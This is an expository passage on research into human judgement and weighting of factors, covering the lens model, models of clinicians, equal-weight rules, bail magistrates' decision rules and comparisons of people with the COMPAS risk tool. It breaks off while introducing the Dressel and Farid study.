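Wrong weights and double counting are easiest to detect when people make many predictions from the same few factors, because researchers can then work out how much weight people gave each factor. Psychologists have run such studies since the 1950s with clinicians, loan officers, weather forecasters and many students. Most use the lens model, a framework that Egon Brunswik devised and his student Kenneth Hammond brought into research on clinical judgement (Dhami and Mumpower, *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, 2018).

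### Two regressions and one equation

Suppose a psychologist reads the test results of 100 patients and rates how likely each one is to be psychotic. Researchers who know the patients' diagnoses can fit two additive models to the same test scores. One predicts the diagnoses, and its weights show how much each score matters for predicting them. The other predicts the psychologist's ratings, and its weights show how much she relies on each score. Both models are fitted by regression, which finds the weights that bring a model's predictions as close as possible to the actual diagnoses or ratings.

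The psychologist's accuracy is the correlation between her ratings and the diagnoses. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that one is no guide to the other. The lens model equation splits accuracy into parts:

ra = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

| Symbol | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ra | Accuracy: correlation between judgements and outcomes | 0.55 |
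| G | Matching: correlation between the two models' predictions | 0.81 |
| Re | Predictability of the world: correlation between outcomes and the first model's predictions | 0.79 |
| Rs | The judge's consistency: correlation between her judgements and the second model's predictions | 0.80 |
| C | Nonlinear remainder: correlation between what the two models fail to explain | 0.05 |

The figures given here come from a working paper by Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), *Determinants of linear judgment*, which combines 259 task environments from 78 works. Each environment is a set of factors and an outcome that a group of people tried to predict, and the 259 together contain almost 320,000 judgements. The version published in 2008 under the same title covers 249 environments from 86 papers, and its conclusions are much the same.

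With these averages, the first part of the equation is 0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80 = 0.51. The second is 0.05 × 0.61 × 0.60, or about 0.02. The total of 0.53 is slightly below the observed 0.55 because multiplying averages does not give quite the same result as averaging products. Nearly all the accuracy comes from the first part, so on average people predicted about as well as someone who adds up the factors using fairly good weights and applies those weights fairly consistently.

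Matching is a lenient measure, however. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the example of two uncorrelated factors. If the first should count twice as much as the second, a judge who reverses the weights still gets a G of 0.80. If the factors correlate at 0.5, G rises to 0.93. Judges with an average G of 0.81 could therefore still have badly wrong weights.

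The measure of consistency is ambiguous too, since it reflects only how closely an additive model can reproduce the judge's ratings. A judge will score low if she changes her mind from day to day, but also if she consistently lets one factor change the weight she gives another, or uses facts that nobody recorded. Correlations also don't reflect whether judgements are too high or too low overall. If a judge overestimated every defendant's risk by 20 percentage points, her correlations would be unaffected, but she might place many defendants on the wrong side of a threshold.

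### More factors, and more overlap between them

Karelaia and Hogarth compared tasks with different numbers of factors.

| Factors | Matching (G) | Accuracy (ra) |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Three | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| More than three | 0.71 | 0.51 |

People's weights matched the factors' actual weights clearly less well when there were more than three factors. Their predictions were also less accurate than with two factors, but Karelaia and Hogarth caution that the difference in accuracy from three factors (0.51 against 0.55) was not significant. The nonlinear remainder was zero in the three-factor tasks and 0.08 in the larger ones, so people with more factors made up some of the loss in other ways, perhaps by using information that the researchers had not included.

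The drop in matching after three factors resembles the one Halford and his colleagues found with interactions, but it probably has a different cause, since these tasks mostly require adding. The larger tasks also included every study done outside the laboratory, and only 15% of them had no redundancy among the factors, compared with 80% of the three-factor tasks. Among tasks with the same number of factors, matching was still worse when redundancy was greater. This is consistent with people counting redundant information twice, though a comparison across different studies can't establish the cause.

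Matching was highest, at 0.91, when all the factors deserved equal weight, and fell to 0.80 when each factor outweighed all the less important ones combined. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people start with simplified expectations about a task, and that roughly equal weights fit those expectations.

### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

Researchers can also use the second regression to make predictions. They can take the weights that best reproduce a clinician's ratings, apply them to patients, and see whether the resulting predictions are more accurate than the clinician's. Building this model requires the clinician's ratings but no diagnoses.

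In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested the idea on data collected by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Twenty-nine clinicians had read the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and had rated, on an 11-step scale, whether each patient was more likely to be psychotic or neurotic. Each profile consisted of 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire. Goldberg compared the ratings with the diagnoses from the patients' hospitals and clinics.

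| Predictor | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Simple formula using five of the scores | 0.44 |
| Best additive model | 0.46 |

For 25 of the 29 clinicians, the model was more accurate than the person. The models kept their advantage when Goldberg tested them on cases he had not used to build them. Models built from half the profiles and tested on the other half were more accurate than the clinicians in 86% of the comparisons. When he used only a tenth of the profiles to build the models, they were more accurate in 72%.

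This happens because clinicians get bored, tired and distracted, so they rate identical profiles differently on different occasions. These random errors largely cancel out when a regression finds the weights that fit hundreds of ratings. The resulting model applies the clinician's usual policy to every patient in the same way, but it loses anything valid in her judgement that an additive rule can't represent. Goldberg derived a formula for the net effect from the lens model equation. For the typical clinician, perfect consistency adds 0.072 to the correlation and losing the nonlinear part subtracts 0.046, for a net gain of 0.026.

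Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians should also remove random errors, and it raised the correlation to 0.35. A model of that average reached 0.33, no better than the average itself, presumably because little inconsistency was left to remove.

But inconsistency explains only a small part of the clinicians' inaccuracy. Removing it raised the typical correlation from 0.28 to 0.31, while a simple formula reached 0.44. The formula adds three scores, including one for signs of schizophrenia, and subtracts two, including one called Pt that measures anxiety and obsessive worry. Figures in Ganzach (1998), *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, a later analysis of the same data, show why subtracting Pt helps. Pt alone was almost useless, correlating with the diagnosis at −0.03, and the schizophrenia score correlated at only 0.19. But the two scores correlated with each other at 0.77, so much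 of what they measured was the same, probably general distress. Subtracting Pt from the schizophrenia score removes this shared part, and the difference correlates with the diagnosis at about 0.32, which is better than the typical clinician managed with all 11 scores.

A clinician who learned separately what each score meant would have no reason to subtract Pt. Although the rule is purely additive, she would also need to know how the two scores overlap.

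### Equal weights

Goldberg's result might mean that clinicians have a good policy but follow it badly. Dawes tested this by comparing models of judges with models whose weights he and a colleague had drawn at random, and with models that gave every factor the same weight. They put all the factors on a common scale and gave each weight the right sign, so that better test scores, for example, always raised a student's predicted grades.

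| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, predicted by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, predicted by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

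The judges' own weights were no better than random ones, except by a hair in the first task, and equal weights beat them every time. The judges evidently knew which way each factor pointed but little about how much it mattered. (The figure of 0.19 for judges in the last row rests on only 23 students.)

Equal weights even beat regression in three of the four rows. Dawes notes that regression needs at least 15 or 20 cases per factor to outperform equal weights, and the grades tasks had only 90 students and 10 factors. Criminal risk tools usually have far more data.

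Random weights do so well because predictions change little when the weights change, as long as the signs stay right. Judges with a crude grasp of the weights would therefore often predict almost as well as judges with an excellent one, so the comparison can't reveal much about their understanding.

Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing relevant factors and judging each one, but bad at combining them. His most striking example is a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors coded several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did.

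He knew of one published exception, in which loan officers did better than the models of their judgements. The 43 officers predicted which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74% of the firms correctly, against 72% for the models. Goldberg later adjusted the financial ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that most of the models then beat the officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone was enough to classify 80% of the firms correctly.

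In all these comparisons, the people and the models had the same information. Whether people or models forecast reoffending better may also depend on what information each has. If Dawes is right, a judge who reviews a risk score should contribute most by adding facts the model lacks, and least by reweighting the facts already in the score.

### Whether experts use interactions

Professionals often say they interpret facts in combination. In 1968, Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer tested this with radiologists who judged from X-rays whether stomach ulcers were malignant. *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) reports that the radiologists used interactions between signs in many instances, but that these interactions had only a slight influence overall. Adding up the separate effects of the signs predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses. *Analyzing use of diagnostic signs*, which seems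 to describe the same experiment, mentions nine radiologists and seven signs. It traces the radiologists' disagreements to differences in how they used the signs.

Slovic then applied the method to two stockbrokers. The first broker chose 11 facts that he considered the minimum he needed to make a recommendation, such as a company's dividend yield and the trend in its profits. Slovic reduced each fact to two values, which gives 2,048 possible companies, and selected 128 of them. Both brokers rated every selected company from 1 (strongly recommend not buying) to 9 (strongly recommend buying). The first had recruited the second because they chose stocks in similar ways, yet their ratings correlated at only 0.32. Only six of the 11 facts, taken singly, significantly affected the first broker's ratings, an early sign of people's limited insight into their own judgments.

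How much the brokers used interactions depends on the measure. Interactions accounted for 7% of the variance in one broker's ratings and 5% in the other's, but for 27% and 19% of the total size of all significant effects. The measures differ because variance grows with the square of an effect. Good near-term prospects raised the first broker's rating by 2.2 points, while a typical interaction changed it by about 0.4. The interaction was about a fifth as large, but explained only about a thirtieth as much variance. Variance is the better guide to how accurate someone will be over many cases, while the size of the effect in points is more relevant to a single company or defendant.

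The brokers' interactions also made sense. The first broker liked a high dividend when a company's profit margin was falling and a low dividend when it was rising. When Slovic showed him a graph of this pattern, he explained that a dividend compensates for poor prospects, whereas a growing company should be reinvesting its money. He may have thought of this explanation only after seeing the graph. Slovic tested all 55 pairs of facts for each broker and found five significant interactions for each, when about three would be expected by chance. But two of the five involved the same pairs of facts for both brokers and had almost the same shape, which is hard to attribute to luck. Since the companies were invented, nobody can tell whether the interactions improved the recommendations.

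Additive models can also fit judgements well when the judge uses interactions. In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, which both Goldberg and Dawes describe, people learned to estimate a value for ellipses that varied in size, shape and greyness. The true value was the sum of three products: size times shape, shape times greyness, and size times greyness. The formula had no term for any single factor, yet an additive model with equal weights correlated with the true values at 0.97. The judgements of a person who had mastered the rule would therefore have appeared almost entirely additive in a regression. For the same reason, the close fit of additive models to the judgements of radiologists and clinicians is weak evidence that these experts ignore interactions.

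Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, found more evidence of non-additive judgment by looking for a particular pattern. An additive rule gives the same result for a patient with scores of 40 and 80 on two equally important scales and a patient with two scores of 60. A clinician who pays most attention to the worst score will rate the first patient as more disturbed. To detect this, Ganzach added to the models of Meehl's 29 clinicians a measure of how widely each profile's scores were spread. The measure was significant for 25 of them, including all 13 staff psychologists. The staff relied on spread more than the 16 trainees did, but were no more accurate (0.285 against 0.281). The measure added only about one percentage point to the share of variance that the models explained, which was 58% on average.

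Some of this nonlinear judgement was valid. Goldberg had tested 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians used, and only one predicted anything an additive model had missed, which is no more than chance would produce. Ganzach's 1998 paper instead measured the spread separately among the scales linked to psychosis and among those linked to neurosis. Adding both measures to the five-score formula raised its correlation with the diagnosis from 0.44 to 0.46 in one group of patients and from 0.41 to 0.45 in another. The clinicians who relied more on these two patterns also had larger nonlinear remainders, so they seem to have picked up something real. Ganzach points out that a single strong symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis at the time, which would make the highest score especially informative.

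These patterns may not be interactions in the strict sense. A clinician who considers each scale separately but finds very high scores disproportionately alarming would produce similar ratings. Ganzach acknowledges this explanation but thinks interaction is the simpler one.

Experts were not significantly more accurate than novices across Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks, although they had a larger nonlinear remainder (0.17 against 0.03). A model of the judge improved on experts by only 0.01, compared with 0.11 for novices. After adjusting for differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts' weights were no closer than novices' to the weights that best predicted the outcome, but that experts applied their weights more consistently.

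### Learning a rule that does not add up

None of this shows whether people can discover an interaction from experience. To test that, psychologists make up cases that follow a known rule, show them to people one at a time and tell them the right answer each time. In *Building Memory Representations for Exemplar-Based Judgment*, Stillesjö, Nyberg and Karlsson Wirebring (2019) used imaginary "death bugs" that differ in their legs, eyes, head and body. Each feature has a more toxic and a less toxic form, so there are 16 possible bugs, with toxicity from 2 to 28.

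The features multiply each other's effects. Switching the weakest feature to its toxic form leaves the rounded toxicity at 2 if the other three features are in their less toxic form, but raises it from 18 to 28 if they are in their toxic form. Percentage risks in the Broward table follow much the same pattern.

The 27 participants practised on ten of the bugs until their estimates were close to the right answers, and later judged all of them. Two models make different predictions about the new bugs. If people have learned a weight for each feature, they can extend the rule to bugs more toxic than any they have seen. If they judge by recalling similar cases, their estimate is an average of the toxicities they remember, weighted towards the most similar bugs. The most toxic bug, at 28, was not in the practice set. Three practice bugs, with toxicities of 18, 12 and 8, differed from it in one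 feature. People who average remembered cases cannot give an estimate above 18.

The memory model fitted the judgements of all but one participant better than the additive rule did. The researchers had chosen a multiplicative task because earlier work had found that such tasks encourage people to rely on memory, whereas people in additive tasks tend to learn weights. Juslin, Karlsson and Olsson (2008), in *Information integration in multiple cue judgment*, call this a division of labour. They argue that people can deliberately combine factors only by adding them one after another, and so rely on their memory of individual cases when factors interact or overlap.

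Not everyone makes this switch. Sundh, Collsiöö and colleagues (2020), in *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, reanalysed an experiment in which people had 300 practice trials with four factors. The rule model fitted best for 56% of people in the additive version, and the memory model fitted best for 63% in the non-additive version. Izydorczyk and Bröder (2021), in *Exemplar-based judgment or direct recall*, also warn that people may remember the right answer for a bug they have seen before. The usual way of fitting memory models does not distinguish this from judging by similarity, so the best evidence comes from bugs that people have never seen.

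Predicting from memory of past cases can work well when new cases resemble old ones. It would work poorly for a judge when the defendant is unusual, or when the only similar cases she remembers are the notorious ones. A judge who predicts this way also has no weights of her own to compare with a model's.

### Poor grasp or uneven application

The lens model equation gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy people lose by weighting cues wrongly and how much they lose by being inconsistent. The table shows the results for the averages across 259 tasks and for Goldberg's typical clinician (G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77, C = 0.08).

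| | Average task | Goldberg's clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from the equation | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| With perfect matching only | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| With perfect consistency only | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| With both | 0.79 | 0.46 |

In the average task, wrong weights and inconsistency reduce accuracy about equally, but for the clinicians, wrong weights matter far more. Inconsistency is therefore a real problem, though it can't fully explain their errors.

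Wrong weights do not prove that people cannot grasp the relationship, because nobody may have told them the right ones. Sundh and colleagues gave people several problems with the same multiplicative structure. When the problem was to find an area from two lengths, 14 of 15 people multiplied, and most answers were exactly right. When they had to estimate someone's performance, with no familiar formula, about half added instead, and few answers were exact. People could multiply two numbers once they knew they should. The evidence that people cannot grasp a relationship is strongest when they have to discover a non-additive rule from outcomes alone, and even then many find another way to give good answers.

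Research on feedback supports the same conclusion. Karelaia and Hogarth compared telling people the outcome of each case, telling them which weights they had been using, and telling them how the factors actually relate to the outcome. Only the last, called task information, clearly improved learning, and there was no evidence that the other two helped. On average, the product of matching and consistency rose by 0.35 with task information, 0.28 with practice but no feedback, and 0.17 when people learned only the outcomes. The groups started from different levels, so these gains are not directly comparable, but the advantage of task information remained after an adjustment for this.

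Judges learn mostly from outcomes, if at all. A judge may hear that someone she released has been arrested again, but she can't find out what a defendant she detained would have done. A points table like the Broward one provides task information because it shows how much each factor counts, which a bare score from 1 to 10 doesn't. Judges who use such a table might gradually learn better weights from it.

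## Bail magistrates who say they weigh many factors

Researchers can compare the weights they calculate from a judge's decisions with the weights she says she uses. The best-known comparison in criminal justice involves English magistrates, most of whom are volunteers. When a court adjourns a criminal case, magistrates decide whether to release the defendant in the meantime, with or without conditions such as living at a particular address, or to keep the defendant in custody.

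For her doctoral thesis, *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, Dhami (2001) sent magistrates a booklet of 41 invented cases, which 81 of them completed. (Dhami and Ayton (2001) is an article with the same title.) Each case gave the defendant's gender, race, age, offence, previous convictions and bail record, and ties to the community, as well as the strength of the prosecution's case, what the prosecution wanted, and what the police had decided about bail. Afterwards the magistrates ranked these nine factors by how much each had influenced their decisions.

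Dhami used 27 of the cases to find a short rule for each magistrate. Each rule checks factors one at a time and stops at the first that points to conditions or custody. If none does, it predicts unconditional bail. Psychologists call such rules "fast and frugal" because the rules ignore most of the information. The best-fitting rule checked only one factor for 61 of the 81 magistrates, two factors for 17, and three factors for the remaining 3.

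One case in the booklet describes an 18-year-old Asian man with no previous convictions, a good bail record and strong community ties. The case against him is strong, the prosecution wants conditions, and the police released him with a surety (someone who guarantees that he will return to court). Either a magistrates' court or the higher Crown Court could try his offence. One magistrate's rule looked like this:

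```
Could the Crown Court try this offence?
├── Yes: conditions or custody
└── No:  unconditional bail
```

The answer is yes, so the rule predicts conditions or custody, which is what the magistrate chose. The defendant's clean record and strong ties don't affect this prediction. A weighted sum of all nine factors came to 2.84, below the 3.52 needed to predict conditions or custody, so it did not predict the magistrate's decision.

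Of the 61 magistrates with a one-factor rule, only 13 had said they relied on that factor most. Picking a factor at random would have produced about seven matches. Gender appeared in the rules of 17% of magistrates, although they tended to rank it as unimportant.

### How well the short rule fits

Dhami compared the short rule with the weighted sum and a simple count of unfavourable facts, and tested all three on seven cases she had not used to build them.

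| Rule | Decisions matched, original cases | Decisions matched, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Short rule | 74% | 66% |
| Weighted sum | 74% | 59% |
| Count of unfavourable facts | 69% | 63% |

These figures are modest, since predicting conditions or custody every time would have matched about 55% of the original decisions. They are modest partly because magistrates were inconsistent. Seven cases appeared twice in the booklet with only the defendant's name changed, and just 29 of the 81 magistrates made the same decision both times on all seven.

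It is also doubtful that the short rule fits the decisions better than the two alternatives. *Bailing and jailing the unknown way* (Bröder, 2002) applied Dhami and Ayton's procedure to simulated decisions and found that the conclusions it produced were not valid. The comparison favoured the short rule, which could use however many factors gave the best fit, while the alternatives had to use all nine. With nine factors to choose from and only 27 decisions to match, one factor will often fit fairly well by chance. The booklet also could not reveal interactions between factors, because Dhami had chosen the smallest set of cases that would separate the effects of single factors.

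So the study doesn't establish that most magistrates look at one fact and ignore the rest. A magistrate who weighed three or four facts unevenly, and sometimes changed her mind, might produce much the same results. The evidence that magistrates disagree with each other is firmer, because they all read the same cases. On the average case, 31% of them did not make the most common decision.

### Paper cases and real hearings

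Judges may also set bail differently in court than they do on paper. *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts* (Ebbesen and Konecni, 1975) compared how San Diego judges set bail in invented cases and in real hearings. The judges paid close attention to the defendant's ties to the area in the invented cases, but in real hearings the amounts they set mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

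Dhami also had observers record real hearings in two English courts, where decisions took little time. In one session that she timed, the average was just over three minutes. Her later article *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003) gives this short rule for one of the courts:

```
Did the prosecution ask for conditions or custody?
├── Yes: conditions or custody
└── No:  Did an earlier court impose conditions or custody?
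         ├── Yes: conditions or custody
         └── No:  Did the police impose conditions or custody?
                  ├── Yes: conditions or custody
                  └── No:  unconditional bail
```

The 18-year-old would get conditions or custody at the first question, because the prosecution asked for conditions. If the prosecution had not asked and no earlier court had restricted him, the surety the police required would have led to the same result.

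All three questions are about what someone else wanted or decided. Relying on them might be reasonable if prosecutors and police had already weighed the offence and the record well. But a magistrate who follows the rule does not check their judgement, and a reviewer who treated a risk score as one more recommendation to follow would not be checking it either.

Written reasons can make a decision based on a few factors look as if it rested on many. Barton Beebe's *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement* (2006) examined 331 American trademark opinions, in which judges work through long lists of factors. It found that a few factors largely decided the outcome, above all how similar the two marks were. Judges then tended to bring their findings on the remaining factors into line, so the opinions read as though every factor had independently pointed the same way.

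### Twenty-one magistrates in Texas

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of real decisions. It covers 22,361 cases that 21 magistrates decided between 2020 and 2025 in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In each case, the magistrate either granted a personal bond, which lets the defendant go without paying, or set bail to be paid first. The researchers fitted decision trees to each magistrate's rulings, using recorded facts such as age, charge and earlier warrants.

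For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a decision tree with at most five questions on any path matched at least 85% of decisions. These trees are small but far larger than Dhami's rules, since five levels of yes-or-no questions can lead to 32 endpoints. They can also represent interactions between factors, because the answer to one question determines which question comes next.

The 85% also excludes about 18% of cases, which the researchers removed as "unexplainable" before fitting these trees. In those cases, none of the many well-fitting trees they had found for the magistrate predicted the decision correctly. A tree that matches 85% of the remaining 82% matches about 70% of all cases. Before the removal, the best tree for each magistrate matched between 60% and 99% of decisions.

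The researchers read the hearing records for 100 of the unexplainable cases and attributed every one to a gap or mistake in the data. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with the boxes for both kinds of bond ticked. In others, the magistrate knew about events outside the county. One defendant had missed a court date because he was in custody elsewhere. The remaining decisions depended on details that the database doesn't record. Two men faced the same class of family assault charge, but only one got a personal bond. He had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, while the other man had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child.

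This is some of the best evidence that reviewers know relevant things a model doesn't, but it is weaker than it looks because the explanations come from the magistrates' own written reasons. The forms for ordinary cases probably contain vivid details too, and a detail that a magistrate wrote down may not have decided the case.

Magistrates also differed from one another. Manchanda and colleagues compared individual cases with a similar case from the same magistrate and another from a colleague. The same magistrate gave the same ruling 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing. However, magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all the cases, so two rulings drawn at random from the full set would agree about 71% of the time. The matched cases therefore probably included a larger share of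 grants. The gap between 76% and 55% is more informative than either figure alone, and it suggests that the outcome depends heavily on who hears the case.

The trees indicate where magistrates differ. Age was among the 15 most important variables for all 21 magistrates, but they used it differently. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for two of the magistrates gave opposite predictions 94% of the time. For 12 magistrates, the top 15 also included whether the defendant was African American, though race may partly stand in for facts missing from the data.

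### Do people know their own weights?

Dhami's results for magistrates are consistent with an older finding. In a 1971 review of research on judgement, Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people overestimate how much they rely on minor factors and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones.

But a mismatch between what people say and what a model finds can have more than one cause. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes these tests as a comparison of two reconstructions, the statistician's from the decisions and the judge's in words, either of which can be wrong. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, criticise the classic studies for relying on simple regressions, which cannot detect, for example, that someone prefers a medium-sized house to both a small and a large one. Many of the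 studies also asked for over 100 judgements, enough to tire people and push them into shortcuts they would not normally take.

Reilly and Doherty questioned whether the weights people state are a good measure of their insight. People might know their weights but have trouble expressing them as numbers, just as most of us can recognise a face more easily than describe it. In work that includes *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), they showed people several sets of weights and asked which was their own. Many could pick it out, which suggests that they had more insight than their descriptions implied.

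Doctors have been less successful at recognising their own policies. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included their colleagues'. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated themselves than the one researchers had calculated from their decisions, so their difficulty was not limited to the calculated policies.

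The strongest evidence that people know how they weigh factors comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed in nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers allowed for shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important attribute. In three experiments with about 240 people each, the average correlation between stated and calculated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. For homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44.

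About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Other participants saw all of someone's choices and earned more money for accurate answers, yet they described that person's weights less accurately than the person did. This suggests that people were not just working out their weights from their choices.

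People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which of three shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with 17% expected by chance. Accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate.

These results don't transfer easily to a courtroom. Morris and colleagues told participants beforehand to notice how they were choosing, and asked them about it immediately afterwards. Participants also had little reason to hide a preference for a big kitchen, but a magistrate who knows that gender affects her decisions might well rank it last. Farber (2026), in a student thesis on food choices, also found far less insight. Only 12.9% of 471 people correctly named the factor that had mattered most in their choices, barely better than picking one of the nine at random.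 Each person made only 27 choices, though, so some of the factor rankings calculated from them may be wrong.

### More facts and more confidence

The magistrates' average confidence that they had made the right decision was 8.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who decided repeated cases more consistently were no more confident than the rest, and neither were those who agreed more often with their colleagues.

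Extra information can raise confidence without improving judgement. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, a real patient's life story in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 five-option questions about the patient's personality and behaviour, and estimated how many they had got right. Between the first instalment and the last, their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, while their estimates of it rose from 33% to 53%. Guessing would have given 20%, so the questions may have been nearly unanswerable from the story.

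Paul Slovic found the same pattern among eight experienced horse-race handicappers, who predict the results of races for betting. Each chose the facts he considered most useful from a list of 88, then predicted past races using his top 5, 10, 20 and 40. On average, their predictions got no better as they used more facts, but their confidence kept rising. Since the handicappers had picked the most useful facts first, the later ones may have mostly repeated what they already knew, but they apparently treated this redundant information as new support for their predictions.

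Similarly, when a judge reads a thick file alongside a risk score, most of the file may repeat what the score already counts, such as the defendant's arrests. The file could still make her more confident in her own estimate, and so more willing to override the score, without making her estimate more accurate.

### The defence of short rules

Using few factors can improve predictions, according to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues. A rule with many weights can fit chance patterns in the cases used to build it, and a short rule is less prone to this. In the comparisons that Dhami reviews, short rules used much less information than regression and predicted new cases better. Equal weights beat regression in some of Dawes's tasks for the same reason. Short rules also seem well suited to predicting reoffending, since the Kentucky model that used only prior arrests came fairly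 close to the best one.

But the argument depends on choosing an informative factor, and Dhami's magistrates chose different ones. The most common factor, previous convictions and bail record, appeared in fewer than a quarter of their rules, so they can't all have been using the best one. Magistrates who rarely learn how their decisions turn out have little chance to discover which factor is best. Because Dhami's cases were invented, nobody can say whose rule was more accurate.

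A short rule may also predict well but work poorly for reviewing a risk score. Suppose a judge sees a score based on nine factors and overrides it because the offence is serious. If the score already includes the seriousness of the offence, she has let that factor outweigh the other eight.

### Giving reasons for an override

Courts and agencies often ask reviewers to explain an override so that someone else can check it. A judge might release the defendant listed at 73% in the Broward table and write that he has a steady job. If the job was her real reason, a supervisor can ask whether employment lowers the risk by that much, and developers can consider adding it to the model. If his age swayed her instead, they will investigate the wrong factor. She may also keep releasing young defendants despite their high scores while believing that their jobs are the reason.

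Poor self-insight also makes double counting harder to spot. The Broward table already adds a point for being 31 or younger, which a judge can check if she knows that a defendant's youth is influencing her. If she attributes her unease to the defendant's "attitude" instead, she has no reason to check whether the table has already counted youth.

How much this matters depends on the judge's reason for overriding the score. If she writes that the charges belong to the defendant's cousin, a clerk can check the court records. If they confirm it, the override is justified, even if something else first made her doubt the score. Most reasons are about how much a factor should count, such as "strong family ties outweigh his record", and no document can confirm that she weighed the factors that way. In a single case, a supervisor has only her explanation, so checking it would mean comparing many of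 her decisions to see whether defendants with strong family ties fare better than similar defendants without them.

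## Forecasting who will reoffend: lay people, judges and algorithms

If a judge overrides a risk score because she thinks the defendant is less dangerous than it suggests, she makes a better decision only if her forecast is better than the model's. Researchers have studied how likely that is by comparing how well people and models forecast the same outcomes. Some studies use online participants, who can receive exactly the same facts as a model. Others use judges' real decisions, which are more relevant but much harder to evaluate.

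### COMPAS and its hidden weights

Much of this research involves COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that dates from 1998. Courts have used it to assess more than a million people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Defendants answer 137 questions after their arrest. These include whether their parents have ever been sent to jail or prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs (*Understanding risk with FOTRES?*). Each defendant gets one score for violent reoffending and another for reoffending of any kind. Both run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counted as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scores rank defendants against a local population, so an 8 does not mean an 80% risk.

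The tool's owner, Equivant, publishes the general form of the calculation but not the weights, and a defendant challenged this secrecy in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) describes how the answers feed into subscales such as criminal involvement and substance abuse. The formula multiplies each subscale, the defendant's current age and their age at first arrest by separate weights, then adds the results. The general score uses three subscales with a total of 26 questions, so most of the 137 answers don't affect it.

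Rudin and colleagues checked part of this description against scores from Broward County. Someone with no earlier arrests and the lowest value on every subscale should have the lowest possible score for their age. If each year of age lowers the score by a fixed amount, these lowest scores should fall on a straight line when plotted against age. They form a curve, so the published description appears to be wrong about age. But the curve doesn't show that age interacts with the defendant's record, because an extra year could lower the score more at 20 than at 50 and still have the same effect whatever the record. Rudin and colleagues assumed that COMPAS adds up its parts and did not test this.

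Outsiders also disagree about how much a defendant's record affects the COMPAS score. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, fitted an additive model to COMPAS scores and found that the number of prior offences mattered most, followed by age. Rudin and colleagues suspect that COMPAS depends less on criminal history than one might expect. They object to such reconstructions because outsiders lack most of the questionnaire answers. If people with drug problems tend to have longer records, for example, a model without the answers about drugs will attribute some of the effect of drug problems to the record.

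A judge who sees only a risk score of 7 can't tell how much of it comes from the defendant's youth, or whether someone made a mistake in calculating it. Rudin and colleagues found many people with long criminal records and low scores, but could not establish whether these scores were errors.

### Twenty strangers and one score

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested whether COMPAS predicts reoffending better than people with no training. They drew 1,000 defendants at random from 7,214 in Broward County and recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years.

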